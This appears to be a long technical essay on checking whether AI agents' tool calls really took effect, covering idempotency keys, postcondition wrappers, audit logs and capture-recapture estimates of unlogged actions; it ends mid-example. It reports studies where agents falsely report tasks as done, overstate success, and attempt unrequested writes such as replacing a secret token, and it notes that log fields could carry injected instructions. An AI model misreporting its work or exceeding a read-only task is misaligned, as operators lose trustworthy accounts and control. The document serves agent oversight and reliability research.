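A durable acknowledgement is a confirmation that the service keeps until the caller has collected it, so a dropped connection only delays it. An experimental MCP feature comes close to this. The server returns a handle for a long-running task, and the client uses it to request the final status. But if the reply containing the handle is lost, the client lacks the handle it needs to request that status.

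Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give an exact rule for when a retry $a$ is justified:

$$\text{AdmitRetry}(a; o, c) = \text{ProtectedReplay}(a, c) \lor \forall w \in W(o,c)\,[\text{Terminal}(w) \land \text{EffectFree}(w)]$$

Here $o$ is what the caller has observed, $c$ is what the service guarantees, and $W(o,c)$ is the set of possible worlds consistent with both. The caller may retry if a valid key protects the request, or if in every possible world the original attempt has ended without an effect. A weak "not found" meets neither condition. Applied to the invoice, their scoring gives the following number of payments after such a reply:

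| What the agent does next | The request never ran | It is still in flight | It ran, but the list is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Waits, or closes the job as paid | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original key leads to exactly one payment in every column. For this to work, the first attempt must have included the key, and the service must still have it stored. The simulated services in Liu and colleagues' tests guarantee that they keep keys for 24 hours. After that, a repeated key alone would no longer justify a retry.

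#### How agents use keys and reads

Li measured the effect of keys in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models and six services. When only the reply went missing, the six frontier models repeated a write in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked for the write before retrying. When the original request was still in flight, they repeated the write in 56%. Waiting rarely helped. The write happened twice in all 123 of these episodes where an agent waited at least a minute before resending, mostly because the agent had waited only as long as the service's documented read delay. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes, and the agent received no error.

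Li then added key support to every write that could cause a duplicate and retested four of the models. Duplicates from requests in flight fell from 61% to 9%, and those from double delivery from 74% to 7%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request caused a duplicate. The remaining late-request duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when retrying, for instance by adding "-retry1".

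Software around the model can avoid both mistakes by attaching the key automatically. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, automatic keys led to exactly one write in 94% of episodes, compared with 84% for software that waited an hour before checking. Episodes took an average of 1.5 simulated minutes with automatic keys and about 50 minutes with the hour-long wait.

Automatic keys would also protect against errors caused by how keys are labeled. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the valid key and an extra, invalid one. When the prompt labeled the extra key "Candidate recovery key", the model reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Alternative key string", it reused the valid key in 39 of 40. Two related models chose correctly every time.

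### Postcondition checks

A postcondition is a testable statement of what must be true after a call if it did what the caller intended. An operator will usually want to check postconditions as well, because many services offer no keys and even a confirmed call can do the wrong thing. Leaving this check to the agent is risky. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), 310 episodes contained an ambiguous reply. The agent successfully read its target's state before any retry in 63 of them, retried first in 12 and did neither in 235. The frontier models Li tested checked far more often, but their instructions also asked them to perform every action exactly once.

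Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put the check in a wrapper, a layer of ordinary software between the agent and the tool. The check only reads data and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". For the cancellation of order 1042, it might look like this, supposing that the shop lets callers list an order's refunds:

```
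def cancellation_took_effect(order_id, price, sent_at):
    try:
        order = shop.get_order(order_id)
        refunds = shop.list_refunds(order_id)
    except ConnectionError:
        return "unknown"
    refunded = sum(r.amount for r in refunds)
    if order.status == "cancelled" and refunded == price:
        return "true"
    if refunded > price:
        return "false"
    if now() - sent_at < LONGEST_DELAY:
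        return "unknown"
    return "false"
```

`LONGEST_DELAY` is the maximum time a request can take to run plus the maximum time reads can be out of date. If the shop publishes neither figure, the operator has to guess.

A "true" verdict means the shop's data shows a cancelled order and a full refund. It doesn't show that the money has reached the card, or that this call made the change, since the customer might have cancelled the order in the same minute. Who cancelled the order matters to someone trying to learn what the call does, but not to someone who only wants the order stopped.

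The two "false" verdicts need different responses. The agent can safely retry if the order is unchanged after the longest delay, but if the shop has refunded too much, another cancellation could make things worse. Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper retries after any "false" verdict, using the same key. The key should prevent a second refund, but a service might also respond to the repeated key by returning the same half-finished result. An operator would do better to treat "nothing happened" and "the wrong thing happened" as separate verdicts.

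#### Partial success and delayed visibility

A check that only confirms a record exists can pass a call that did only part of its work. In one of Mansoor and colleagues' tasks, an agent records an invoice, and a fault may create the row without some of its fields. A check for the row's existence alone still returns "true". Their fuller version also compares the invoice number and the amount.

Even then, a postcondition can easily leave something out. Another of their tasks is to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, but the printed postcondition covers only the customer's status and activation date.

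A complete record can also contain a wrong value. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand et al., 2026) tested agents that operate old Windows programs through the screen. One agent added a patient to a dental practice's database and reported success, but had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. The patient's record existed, so only comparing its values with the intended ones could reveal the error.

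Delayed visibility causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the shop answers reads from a copy of its database that runs 30 seconds behind. The agent cancels order 1042, gets a timeout, reads the order two seconds later and still sees "paid". A check that can return only "true" or "false" returns "false", and the agent cancels again, perhaps triggering a second refund. The version above returns "unknown" until the delay has passed.

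Li found this mistake in agents that read before resending after a lost reply. They caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases when reads lagged and 0.8% when reads were current. Across all faults where the write had gone through, agents caused duplicates in 13% of cases on services that offered no way to read the result and about 30% on services that did. Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

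#### The Verified Tool Calls experiments

Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper on the customer and invoice tasks in a simulator that injected four kinds of fault: timeouts after the request had gone out, delayed visibility, partial success and conflicts with other changes. At the high fault level, their probabilities were 35%, 25%, 15% and 10%, respectively. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite ran every task. The baseline agent was told to retry failed calls without checking and to omit keys. The wrapper checked first, retried at most once and supplied a key. The researchers ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for 300 runs in total.

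| Task | Fault level | Success, baseline → wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline → wrapper | *p* for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 0.0502 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 0.0622 |
| Activate customer | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% | 0.0040 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% | 0.0157 |
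| Record invoice | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% | 0.0002 |

Duplicates fell in every row. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in all settings, but two of the six *p*-values are just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The baseline was also weak, because its instructions required the behaviour that causes duplicates. Many agents would check whether a call took effect at least some of the time, even without a wrapper.

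Much of the damage does not show up in the success rates. At the high fault level, the wrapped agent succeeded in every customer run, but a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate effect.

A separate test on the customer task examined which part of the wrapper helped. Blind retries succeeded in about 58% of runs and caused duplicates in 42%. Checking without ever retrying had 80% success and 20% duplicates, while checking before a retry had 72% success and 28% duplicates. The difference between the two checking methods may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the retry improved the results.

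### Changing the interface and nothing else

The wrapper changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each would help alone. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tests them separately with a framework called AFT-Bench. Each comparison changes one feature of the tool's interface and keeps the task, the underlying system, the fault and the model the same. In the test of lost replies, for example, the system accepts the request, starts work, commits the change and generates a reply, which the test program then drops.

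Three models took part: Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows their pooled results in percentage points.

| Feature of the interface | Fault | Change with the feature | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to resume a call | The connection breaks | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| A stored record of the call's progress | The calling process loses its memory | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
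| Protection against repeats | The reply goes missing after the change | 56.9 fewer duplicates | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| Conditions on writes | Data or permissions change after planning | 50.0 fewer unsafe changes | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| A postcondition check | The tool reports the wrong outcome | 27.8 fewer wrong final claims | 18.1 to 37.5 |

The two perfect scores mean that every run recovered with the feature and none did without it. They show that the features work against the faults they are meant for, but they don't measure how common those faults are. Wang gives the same caution about all the results. A smaller test on a persistent SQLite database gave similar results, with nine duplicates and three unsafe changes under the weaker interfaces and none under the stronger ones.

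The postcondition check reduced wrong final claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about what it claimed. A careful model can therefore replace some checking, but it still needs a stored record of the call to reason from.

### Checking for extra and omitted writes

A postcondition check can pass even though the call also changed something else. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The database has a trigger, a piece of code that runs on every such update, and it inserts a notification that nobody approved. The call succeeds, and reading the invoice back confirms the new status.

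Their system, EffectMatch, compares everything that a call changed with a list fixed in advance. Let $A$ be the approved changes and $E$ the observed ones. The verdict is

$$\text{Outcome}(A,E) = \begin{cases} \text{exact} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E = A \\ \text{diverged} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E \neq A \\ \text{indeterminate} & \text{if nobody has established that } E \text{ is complete} \end{cases}$$

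On a PostgreSQL database, EffectMatch runs the call inside a transaction and holds the transaction open. It records every write to the monitored tables, including writes by triggers, and compares them with the approved list. If they match, it commits the transaction. Otherwise, it rolls everything back. This applies state comparison to live calls, so a bad result can be undone before it becomes permanent.

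The approved list has to come from the task, since the name of a call doesn't determine what belongs on the list. In one test, a customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in an order containing a delivered phone and an unshipped phone case. The researchers worked out beforehand that the case should be cancelled with a refund of 35 and the phone left unchanged. When they changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result.

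They did the same for 12 business tasks and injected four kinds of fault: omitted writes, duplicated writes, altered values and extra changes. An ordinary workflow, which discards its work only when a tool reports an error, saved all 117 wrong results. EffectMatch saved none of them and let through all 36 fault-free runs.

A larger test covered 206 tasks, each with a saved correct run as its reference. Omitting a write produced a wrong final state in 354 of 618 runs. In the other 264, the final state was still correct, so counting every missing call as a failure would have raised many false alarms.

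#### What the GitHub test could read back

Few operators have this much access to a remote service. Zhang and colleagues ran a test on GitHub with access closer to what an outside caller usually has. It covered eight operations on issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks), such as creating, renaming and closing them. After each change, the program fetched the issue again and compared five fields: title, body, open or closed state, labels and assignees.

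Of the 120 runs, 40 were normal, and all of these matched. In another 40, somebody else's edit to the title caused a mismatch, and the program detected it every time. In the last 40, the program could not read the issue, and it stopped the agent's next step.

The comparison covers only those five fields as they were when read. It can't show whether the agent's request or another edit changed the title, and it can't undo anything. It also doesn't cover emails to people who follow the issue.

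### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

Asking the agent whether the call worked is the easiest check, but it adds no independent evidence about the service, because the agent's answer rests on the replies it received and whatever it chose to read. Agents also misreport what they have seen. In Li's experiments, they reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate.

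Reintjes and colleagues compared agents' reports with the actual state of the system in 28 tasks, with one run per task. With instructions written by experts, Kimi K2.5 reported success 20 times and was wrong 8 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 reported success 25 times and was wrong 3 times. Much stronger models have come out since, and there were too few runs to give precise rates, but a report of success was not enough to establish that the data was right.

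*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It defines a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't fully support it. Its percentages have different bases, which are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it is a percentage of |
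|---|---|
| 37.24% | 162 of 435 sampled work reports contained at least one unfaithful claim |
| 69.3% | 235 of 339 problem claims overstated the success of the work. All 339 came from cases where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted or corrected the error |
| 40.28% | 342 of 849 user messages from such challenged cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions |

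The 37% is a share of reports, not of claims, and most reports contain several claims. The 69% describes only errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstate their success across all reports. Users may also notice a failed feature more readily than a wrong explanation.

Yang and colleagues also caution that 37.24% describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection. The conversations come from public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs. The reports are about code, and nobody knows whether agents that cancel orders or pay invoices misreport their work as often.

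Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the project's main repository, but the pull request (the proposed change under review) was tracking a contributor's copy. The push succeeded, but the pull request still lacked the requested change. Fetching the pull request would have revealed this.

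Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's claims with its records. It found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while the detector's underlying model found 59.71% when simply asked to look for them. But the detector checks only the agent's records, so if a service replies that it has cancelled an order when it hasn't, those records will support the agent's false report.

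## What a service's audit trail can prove

A service keeps its own audit trail, so the agent's mistakes and false reports don't carry over into it. If an agent claims to have cancelled order 1042 and the shop's trail contains no such request, the claim needs checking, although it may still be true.

"Audit log" can mean any of three records, and they answer different questions.

| Record | Entry for order 1042 | What it answers | What it leaves open |
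|---|---|---|---|
| Log of requests | At 09:31 the agent's key requested a cancellation, and the shop answered 200 | Who asked for what, and when | Which data changed |
| Log of changes | At 09:31 the status went from "paid" to "cancelled" | Which fields changed | Who or what caused the change, unless the entry includes a request ID |
| Stored history of values | Full copies of the order from 09:14 and 09:31 | What the order looked like at a past time | Who changed it, and why |

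With a stored history, it is possible to compare the states before and after a call weeks later, even if nobody planned to. A change log can also include changes that no outside caller requested, such as a nightly job's cancellation of unpaid orders.

### A CloudTrail record, field by field

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases, and CloudTrail is its audit service. AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* includes a sample record of a user named Nikki stopping two virtual machines. The meanings below come from *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, also by AWS.

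| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 19 July 2023, 21:14:20 UTC | When AWS completed the request, by its own clock |
| `userIdentity` | Nikki, with an access key ID | Whose credential made the request |
| `eventSource`, `eventName` | EC2, `StopInstances` | The service and the operation requested |
| `sourceIPAddress`, `userAgent` | 192.0.2.0, the AWS command-line tool | Where the request came from, and through which software |
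| `requestParameters` | Two machine IDs, with `force` set to false | What the caller asked for |
| `responseElements` | Both machines went from "running" to "stopping" | What the service answered |
| `requestID` | A long identifier | The request, as numbered by the service that received it |
| `eventID` | Another long identifier | This log entry |
| `readOnly` | false | The operation is not a read |

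The AWS audit entry gives the machines' state as "stopping", not "stopped". This is good evidence that AWS accepted the request and began to act on it, but an operator who needs to know whether the machines stopped has to check their current state.

In another sample, a user named Terry calls `UpdateTrail` with a name that doesn't exist. Nothing changed, but only the error code `TrailNotFoundException` shows this, so anyone who counts events by name will count failed attempts too. `responseElements` is null both in Terry's failed call and in a successful one that adds a user to a group, so a null value doesn't show whether a call succeeded. Even a missing error code isn't conclusive, because some AWS services put their error details inside `responseElements`.

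CloudTrail removes secret keys from its records, and by default it omits the request parameters or the response if either exceeds 100 KB.

### What services record by default

AWS's *How CloudTrail works* distinguishes management events, such as stopping a machine, from data events, such as reading a stored file. Google Cloud makes a similar split, and its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that Admin Activity logs record changes to the configuration or metadata of resources. Its *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* lists which logs a customer has to switch on. AWS also offers a separate log of requests to its S3 file storage, but delivers it on a "best-effort basis".

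| Record | On by default? | Delay, retention or completeness |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail event history | Yes, for management events | Covers the past 90 days |
| CloudTrail trail | No, the customer creates it | Entries typically arrive in about 5 minutes, without a guarantee. The customer decides how long to keep them |
| S3 server access log | No | Most entries arrive within a few hours, but some may come much later, twice or never |
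| Google Admin Activity log | Yes, and customers can't disable it | Google always writes it |
| Google Data Access log | No, except for the BigQuery database | Starts when the customer enables it |

Both companies therefore log changes to the setup by default and mostly leave it to the customer to enable logging of access to stored data. Many business agents rarely create servers but read and edit customer records all day, so an operator who wants to check that work later has to enable the relevant log before the agent starts. Coverage also changes over time. AWS notes that its services add new event types, and that a full 90-day record of a new type exists only 90 days after its introduction.

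This delay makes an audit trail a poor guide to whether an agent should retry a request. An agent that loses a reply and searches CloudTrail 30 seconds later will probably find nothing, whether or not the request succeeded. Fetching the resource directly is faster. The trail is more useful the next day, for reconstructing what the agent did.

### Matching the agent's log with the service's

The best link between two logs is an identifier that appears in both. AWS returns request identifiers with its responses and includes them in some CloudTrail entries, so the software around an agent should save the identifiers from every call.

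The operator most needs to match a call to its audit record when the reply is lost, but the identifier is lost with it. The operator can then compare the credential, operation, resource and time instead. This works well for an unusual call, such as stopping one particular machine, and badly for the fifth of ten identical calls in a minute. The operator also has to allow for some difference between the times, because the agent's log probably records when it sent the request by its own clock, while `eventTime` is when AWS finished handling it.

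| Agent's log | Service's trail | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A call without a reply | One entry, no error | The service handled the request, and the reply got lost |
| A call without a reply | No entry | The request never arrived, the entry is late, or the trail doesn't cover this operation |
| One call | Two entries with different request IDs | A client library resent the request, or another program made the same call |
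| One call | Two entries with the same request ID | The log contains a duplicate |
| A successful call | An entry with an error | The agent misread the reply, or the match is wrong |
| No call | An entry under the agent's credential | Another program uses the credential, the agent's log lost a line, or the service acted on the agent's behalf |

In the final case, the audit trail can reveal side effects. AWS CloudFormation sets up a group of resources from a template, so one `CreateStack` call can lead to further calls that create machines, disks and databases. CloudTrail records those calls too, and the `invokedBy` field identifies the ones that an AWS service made. An operator can use these records to see what the original call set off without relying on the call's description.

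### Effects that leave no entry

Suppose the constructed shop keeps an unusually generous trail. It logs every change and every outgoing message, labels each with the request that caused it, and lets the agent's operator read the result:

```
09:31:04  req-88  orders/1042.status     "paid" -> "cancelled"
09:31:04  req-88  products/77.available  12 -> 14
09:31:05  req-88  refund request to payment company, reply 202
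09:31:05  req-88  email to mail provider, reply 202
09:31:06  req-88  notice to warehouse, reply 200
```

The audit trail contains traces of all five effects, while the response contains a trace of only one. But the trail's last three lines record only messages leaving the shop and the other companies' first replies. The warehouse's 200 means that its server received the notice. If a worker had already loaded the parcel onto a van, the customer will get both the goods and the refund, and the shop's trail will be the same as if the parcel had gone back on the shelf. The warehouse's own systems may record which happened, but neither the agent nor its operator can access them.

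### "There is an entry, so the call did what it describes"

This inference needs at least five premises.

1. *Nobody has altered the entry.* CloudTrail offers a check that its log files haven't changed since delivery, so this premise is often the easiest to establish.
2. *The facts in it come from the service.* Some come from the caller. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, point out that callers choose file names and user agent strings, and that the provider records them word for word. A language model that reviews logs could even mistake text in these fields for instructions, so they should reach it only as clearly marked data.
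3. *The request succeeded and the change is complete.* Terry's update failed, and Nikki's machines were still stopping.
4. *The service's answer was true.* A log that copies the response also copies its errors. In a study of business agents, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, describe an agent that tried to act as another user on the ServiceNow platform. It found what looked like the right address and received status 200, but the switch never took effect, because it depended on browser cookies. A log of requests would show a success.
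5. *The reader understands the fields.* Bechard and colleagues also mention a setting in the business software ERPNext called `so_required`. Setting it to 1 allows invoices without sales orders, the reverse of what the name suggests.

CloudTrail's `responseElements` field records the service's own response, so a caller who already received that response gets only a second copy from it. A change log is stronger evidence if the database writes it as the data changes.

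An entry that passes all five tests proves only what it describes. The shop's request log could be correct in every field and still omit the refund.

### "There is no entry, so nothing happened"

A missing log entry is weaker evidence than a recorded one, because an entry can be missing for many ordinary reasons. The trail may not cover this kind of operation, or it may have been off at the time of the call. The entry may not have arrived yet, or its retention period may have run out. The search may have covered the wrong account, credential or Region (AWS's term for a group of data centres in one area). The service may also have lost the record.

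The strength of the last premise depends on the log. AWS says that a record may never reach S3's server access log. CloudTrail can add an `addendum` field to an entry that came late or needed correction, and one of the listed reasons is an outage in the service that should have logged the event, which AWS calls "exceptionally rare". Google's Admin Activity logs, which are always written, support the inference best, but only for changes to configuration and metadata.

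A tester can check most of these premises together by making a harmless call of the same kind with the same credential and waiting for its entry. If the entry appears after six minutes, the trail covers the operation and the search works. The missing entry from yesterday is then fairly good evidence that no request arrived, unless the settings changed overnight or that one record got lost.

Protection against tampering doesn't help detect actions that were never logged. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) explains that an entry nobody wrote leaves no gap in a chain of signed entries.

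### Whose action was it?

The `userIdentity` field identifies a credential. If Nikki had let an agent use the command-line tool on her computer, the entry for the two machines could have been the same in every relevant field. The PocketOS agent likewise used a token that Crane had created, so a trail based on credentials would presumably have pointed to Crane's account.

In AWS, a user or program can take on a role and receive a temporary credential for a session. Manivannan and Alharthi note that CloudTrail attributes actions taken with that credential to the session. Grouping log entries by session splits up the work of an actor that used several sessions, while grouping them by network address can merge unrelated actors.

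An MCP server can blur attribution further by passing its caller's token on to another service. The other service's trail then records the token's owner, although the server composed the request. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and flagged this pattern in 98 of them, or 0.68%. A manual check confirmed 33 of 42 alarms, which lowers the estimate to 0.54%. That may still be too low, because Kraishan also found the pattern in two of 120 inspected files that the scanner had cleared.

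When each agent has its own credential, its actions can usually be distinguished from a person's. Saved request identifiers help with the remaining cases because they link an audit entry to one agent's log, even when several agents share an account.

### Estimating what two logs both missed

Matching only finds actions that appear in at least one log. Some may appear in neither, and a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many from the overlap between the logs. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

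Suppose the agent's log has 180 actions, the service's trail has 150, and 135 appear in both. The trail therefore caught 135 of the 180 actions in the agent's log, or 75%. If it also caught 75% of the actions that the agent's log missed, its 150 entries are 75% of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{180 \times 150}{135} = 200$$

The two logs together contain $180 + 150 - 135 = 195$ different actions, so an estimated 5 are in neither.

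The estimate assumes that the logs are independent, meaning that an action's chance of appearing in one log doesn't depend on whether the other recorded it. If a network outage kept another 40 actions out of both logs, the logs would still contain 180 and 150 actions, with 135 in both, and the estimate would still be 200. But the true total would be 240, so the logs would have missed 45 actions rather than 5.

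Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the operator fails to match 15 of the 135 actions common to both records, the formula gives $180 \times 150 / 120 = 225$, which is 25 more than with correct matching. False matches lower the estimate.

#### Two telemetry logs and an outage

Theodoro tested the method on a rig with a hidden ledger that counted every action. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run. The programs making the calls produced one telemetry log (an automatic record of activity), and the servers receiving the calls produced another. Each log passed through its own relay. In the main condition, the rig killed both relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Theodoro planned 300 such runs and excluded 23 under integrity rules fixed in advance, mostly for timing faults. Many of these faults coincided with the test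 laptop sleeping or running low on battery.

With the two telemetry logs alone, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of the remaining 277 runs. On average, about 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and the estimate was 54 too low, so it accounted for almost none of the loss. This is the outage problem from the worked example, since actions missing from one log were usually missing from the other too.

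Theodoro then added a record of the end state, meaning the data and outgoing messages that remained after the run. This record was far from complete. It missed about 40% of the actions, because later actions had overwritten or undone them. But that has little to do with whether a relay was down, so the end state could serve as the second catch. Adding up Theodoro's published counts for the 277 runs gives this table:

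| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one telemetry log | 46,294 | 30,323 |
| In neither telemetry log | 9,223 | 6,252 |

Without the ledger, an investigator would know every number except the 6,252. The formula for the missing cell gives

$$\frac{30{,}323 \times 9{,}223}{46{,}294} \approx 6{,}041$$

which is about 3% too low. It comes so close because the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs lost and 60.4% of the others, so the independence assumption nearly held on average.

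The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 individual runs, and the median error was about four actions. This result met the target Theodoro had registered beforehand. Counting the 23 excluded runs as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too few to show that the method reaches 90%.

#### When the estimate fails without warning

In four earlier studies, Theodoro simulated the loss of lines from complete logs of agents' work. When matching was exact and lines were lost independently, about 95% of intervals contained the true count. Under other conditions, far fewer did.

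| Condition | Intervals containing the true count |
|---|---|
| Matching infrastructure records by what the action did, without an ID | 40.1% |
| The agent could run many actions in one script, and no log listed them separately | 75.9% |
| Logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time | 55.9% |
| Logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state couldn't show | 18.7% |

These failures aren't visible in the output. In the last case, the intervals were barely wider than when the method worked. An operator therefore has to use the system's design to judge whether the assumptions hold, checking what each log covers and what could make several logs fail at once.

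In the successful experiment, each run also spread the start times of its sessions over 100 seconds, so an outage hit some sessions early and others late. A single agent wouldn't have that advantage. The end state showed only 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session, compared with 81% from the last fifth, so if one agent works alone and the outage falls near the start of its session, the estimate will tend to be too low.

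Even a good estimate is only a number. It can't identify the missing actions, and it covers no effects beyond the actions themselves.

### An audit of business agents' writes

Bechard and colleagues checked individual requests instead of estimating a total. They gave agents 729 tasks on ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (business administration). A "terminal" agent wrote its own API requests on a command line, and a "tool-use" agent chose from the tools of an existing MCP server. They ran each type of agent with four models.

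The scoring program checked whether the requested result existed, but not whether anything else had changed. The researchers therefore went through every state-changing request in 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 tool-use runs.

| Finding | Terminal agent | Tool-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one write | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Writes per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Writes that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
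| Created two records when the task asked for one | 2 of 200 tasks | 0 of 200 |
| Attempted a write when the task only asked for information | 9 of 465 tasks | 2 of 466 |

Most of the terminal agent's many writes were retries, and the platform rejected almost a third of them. A reviewer who counted each logged write as a change would greatly overcount the changes this agent made.

The few unrequested writes could still matter. One GitLab task asked the agent to read the secret token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead. In another case, an agent created two problem records for one request. The scoring program passed it because a matching record existed, but the request log showed the duplicate.

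Tool-use agents had fewer problems of this kind, but not necessarily because they were more careful. On 12 ServiceNow tasks where no tool did what the agents needed, they created scripts that ran on the server. Bechard and colleagues consider these scripts harder to audit than the direct requests they replaced.

The audit's conclusion that unintended writes are rare is fair for extra requests on simple tasks like the ones it covered. The audit used the agents' own traces, which contain what each agent sent and what the platform returned. It had to exclude agents that worked through a web browser, because a click that submits a form looks the same in their traces as one that opens a menu. A server-side log could probably have distinguished those clicks.

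Neither kind of request log would have recorded the further changes an accepted write triggered inside the platform. If closing a support ticket had also closed five linked tickets, the audit would have counted one requested write and no unintended ones. Comparing the whole database before and after the run would have revealed the five linked closures.

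## What the maintainers of a remote system can confirm

Maintainers, the people who run or change a remote system, can often confirm what a request log doesn't show, such as whether closing one support ticket also closes the tickets linked to it. But maintainers hold very different positions, so an operator should first work out which of them could know the answer.

| Maintainer | Can know | Usually can't know |
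|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the vendor, such as the constructed shop | Scheduled jobs, subscribers to order events, backup layout, planned changes | What the bank or the warehouse did with a message |
| A company's own platform team | Which internal programs read from the system | How a vendor's product works inside |
| The author of an MCP server that wraps someone else's API | What the wrapper sends, and when it retries | What the service does with the request |
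| A volunteer who runs an open-source project | What the code does, and what the next release will change | How a particular company has configured its copy |

The author of a tool server is often the easiest to reach and the least informed about remote effects.

### What no outside test reveals

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) includes facts that only insiders could have known. GitLab hosts software projects. Part of the load on its database that day came from a background job that was deleting an employee's account and data. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and the account was accidentally scheduled for removal. An outsider testing the abuse form would probably have seen no sign of that job.

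GitLab removes all webhooks when it copies its production database to its staging environment, so that nobody triggers them by accident. A call tested in staging therefore doesn't notify the subscribers it would notify in production, and only someone with access to the production webhook list can identify them.

Backup layout is just as hard to see from outside, since a customer can't tell whether a backup sits on the same disk as the data. Customers also can't test a change the vendor has planned but not released, though vendors announce some of these in change notices.

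### When to rely on the answer

A maintainer's answer is testimony, which the operator accepts because the maintainer is in a position to know. It is good evidence if the maintainer knows the version and configuration in use, has understood the question and has no reason to slant the answer. Even a competent and honest maintainer can be unfamiliar with that version or configuration, or misunderstand the question.

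In early 2023, Google Cloud's operators set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and left one parameter blank in an internal tool. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system filled in a default that nobody knew about, a fixed one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. The system deleted UniSuper's private cloud in May 2024. UniSuper got no warning, because Google sent notices only before deletions that a customer had started. If UniSuper had asked in April whether anything was due to delete its systems, the operators would probably have said no in good faith. The right answer was in that deployment's settings, so it is better to ask a maintainer to look up a value than to ask how the system normally works.

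In January 2017, GitLab's staff would have said that they had daily backups. Then an engineer accidentally erased about 300 GB from the main database, and they found that the storage for those backups was empty. The backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time, the mail server rejected the emails reporting the errors, and nobody was responsible for testing the backups. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer had happened to make six hours earlier. Asking the staff when they had last restored a backup would have been much more useful than asking whether they had backups.

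Misunderstandings can happen even inside one company. In April 2022, a team at Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, asked another team to delete an outdated app from customers' sites. It supplied the IDs of the sites instead of the IDs of the app. The API accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the ID referred to. Atlassian (2022) describes in its post-incident review how the mistake got through three checks:

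- Reviewers looked at which endpoint the script called and how, but not at what the IDs referred to.
- The IDs did not exist in the staging environment, so a test there could not expose the error.
- A first production run on 30 sites went well, because its IDs dated from before the misunderstanding.

The next run deleted 883 whole sites in 23 minutes, and some customers waited up to 14 days to get theirs back. If someone had asked the reviewers whether the script deletes the app, they could have correctly answered "yes" for the IDs they had in mind. Anyone who asks a maintainer about an action should therefore describe the object in words as well as by ID, and ask the maintainer to confirm that the two match.

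A vendor usually has an interest in making its own service look good. Google Cloud's admission that its operators left the parameter blank is believable because it was embarrassing to make. In the same post, Google calls its infrastructure "the most resilient and stable cloud infrastructure in the world", a claim that deserves very little trust. Most of the post's other statements fall somewhere in between. UniSuper could check for itself that its backups in Google's storage had survived, but customers have to take Google's word that no other deployment is at risk. Non-commercial motives matter too, since a volunteer with a full inbox may write "should be fine" just to close the question.

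### A model enquiry

The following enquiry to the constructed shop tries to guard against all three failures.

```
We run an agent that will cancel orders for merchant M-3107, a live
account with automatic refunds on.

Request:  POST /orders/1042/cancel, no body, orders:write token
Object:   order 1042, two units of product 77, paid by card, unshipped
Version:  your API description 1.4.0. Which software release answers
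          requests from this account?
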